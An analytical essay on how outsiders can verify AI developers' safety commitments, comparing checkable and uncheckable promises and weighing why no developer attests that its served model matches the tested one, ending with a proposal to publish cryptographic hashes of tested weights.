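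Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for protecting model weights in June 2025. In it, a small security chip measures the software at each stage as the server starts, and another server releases the keys that decrypt the weights only if the measurements match the expected values. A thief who altered the software could not get the keys. Anthropic called the design an early sketch, so it is weaker evidence of adoption than Apple's and Google's working services.

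All three designs help the company that pays for them. Privacy attracts customers, and securing model weights protects one of a developer's most valuable assets. A developer could use similar hardware to show that it serves the model it tested, but much of the benefit would go to regulators, the public and customers who might otherwise never notice that the model had changed.

### Comparing the cases

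Companies have mostly kept the promises that outsiders could easily check, such as describing their models' abilities and publishing risk reports. OpenAI's promise of computing power, which outsiders could not check, apparently went badly. The theory predicts this pattern, but promises that are easy to check are often also easy to keep. Publishing a report is much easier than giving up a fifth of a company's chips, so the same pattern could appear even if verification made no difference.

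The companies also chose what to promise. A developer that expects to miss a target has a good reason to describe it vaguely or never announce it, so checkable promises have a better record than they otherwise would. To separate this effect from the effect of outside checks, researchers would need to compare similar companies that made the same promise, some with outside checks and some without, and no such comparison exists.

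It is also easy to miss a breach of a promise that nobody can check. The public learned of the breach involving OpenAI's alignment team because people left and talked to journalists. Another company might have broken a similar promise without anyone outside noticing. There are so few cases, and most of the detailed ones come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so one more leak could change the pattern considerably.

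The cases are fairly good evidence that a low cost of verification is not enough to make developers provide evidence. Companies could have announced their bug bounties for almost nothing, and OpenAI could have had its pause audited for a tiny fraction of what the pause cost, but outsiders didn't get the evidence in either case.

### Why no developer ties the served model to the tested one

No leading developer of closed models appears to give the public an attestation that the model it serves is the one evaluators tested. In August 2026, noze wrote that people who receive a model's output have no cryptographic way to verify which weights produced it. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, can log requests and answers, but logging is off by default and the logs do not prove which weights ran.

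Models with published weights are a partial exception. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, repeat the safety tests and run the same model privately. A customer who uses another company's copy still has to trust that company or check the answers it returns.

Computing overhead is a weak explanation for the lack of attestation. Well-configured protected servers lose only 1 to 3% of their throughput, and The Next Web puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new internal monitoring at 20%. A company that accepts 20% for one safety measure could probably accept 3% for another. The comparison is imperfect because monitoring helps OpenAI control its own systems, while attestation mainly helps others trust them. Overhead may have been a better explanation a few years ago, before the hardware could protect large models across several GPUs.

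Secrecy better explains the absence of attestation, because someone outside the company has to read the attested software. Apple lets researchers inspect its software, but a leading AI developer may regard its serving code and hidden instructions as trade secrets. Public fingerprints would also let competitors and customers see each time the developer changed the model. But an auditor could inspect the code in private and confirm the fingerprints, so secrecy justifies keeping the code unpublished much better than it justifies having no attestation at all.

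Engineering work is probably a larger obstacle than running costs. Developers update their serving software constantly and often use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and would need a trustworthy attestation for each. The engineers who could build this also work on security, speed and new products. After the incidents of 2026, a developer might reasonably ask them to strengthen its containment first.

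Customers do not seem to be demanding verification of safety commitments. Harack expects companies to gain business by proving which model they serve and how they handle data, since people are less willing to buy what they cannot trust. That has happened with privacy, where a bank or a phone owner can easily see what might go wrong. But a customer who is satisfied with a model's answers has less reason to ask whether its weights match those in a safety report, and the people most at risk from an untested model may not be its customers.

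Reluctance to be bound would also explain why developers haven't published fingerprints of their models. With public fingerprints, a developer could not quietly replace a tested model with a cheaper or less restricted one. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment shows that a company may want to drop a promise that becomes burdensome. But Anthropic also let METR publish findings without a veto, so it accepts some outside constraints. Nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether they are reluctant or just have a long list of more urgent work.

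Low demand and engineering priorities therefore seem the best explanations for now, with secrecy making both worse. Reluctance may matter just as much, but the evidence for it is indirect.

A much smaller step could help separate these explanations. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights of every model it tests, alongside the test results. A processor that hashes a gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes to hash a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. The developer would not need protected chips, new serving software or an outside reader of its code. An auditor could later compare the cryptographic commitment with the weights on the company's servers, though the commitment itself would not show which model customers were using.

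A government department or large bank could ask for such a fingerprint in its next contract. If the developer agreed, lack of demand was probably an important reason for the delay. If it refused, even though a fingerprint is easy to provide and reveals little to competitors, outsiders would have much better evidence that it did not want to be bound.
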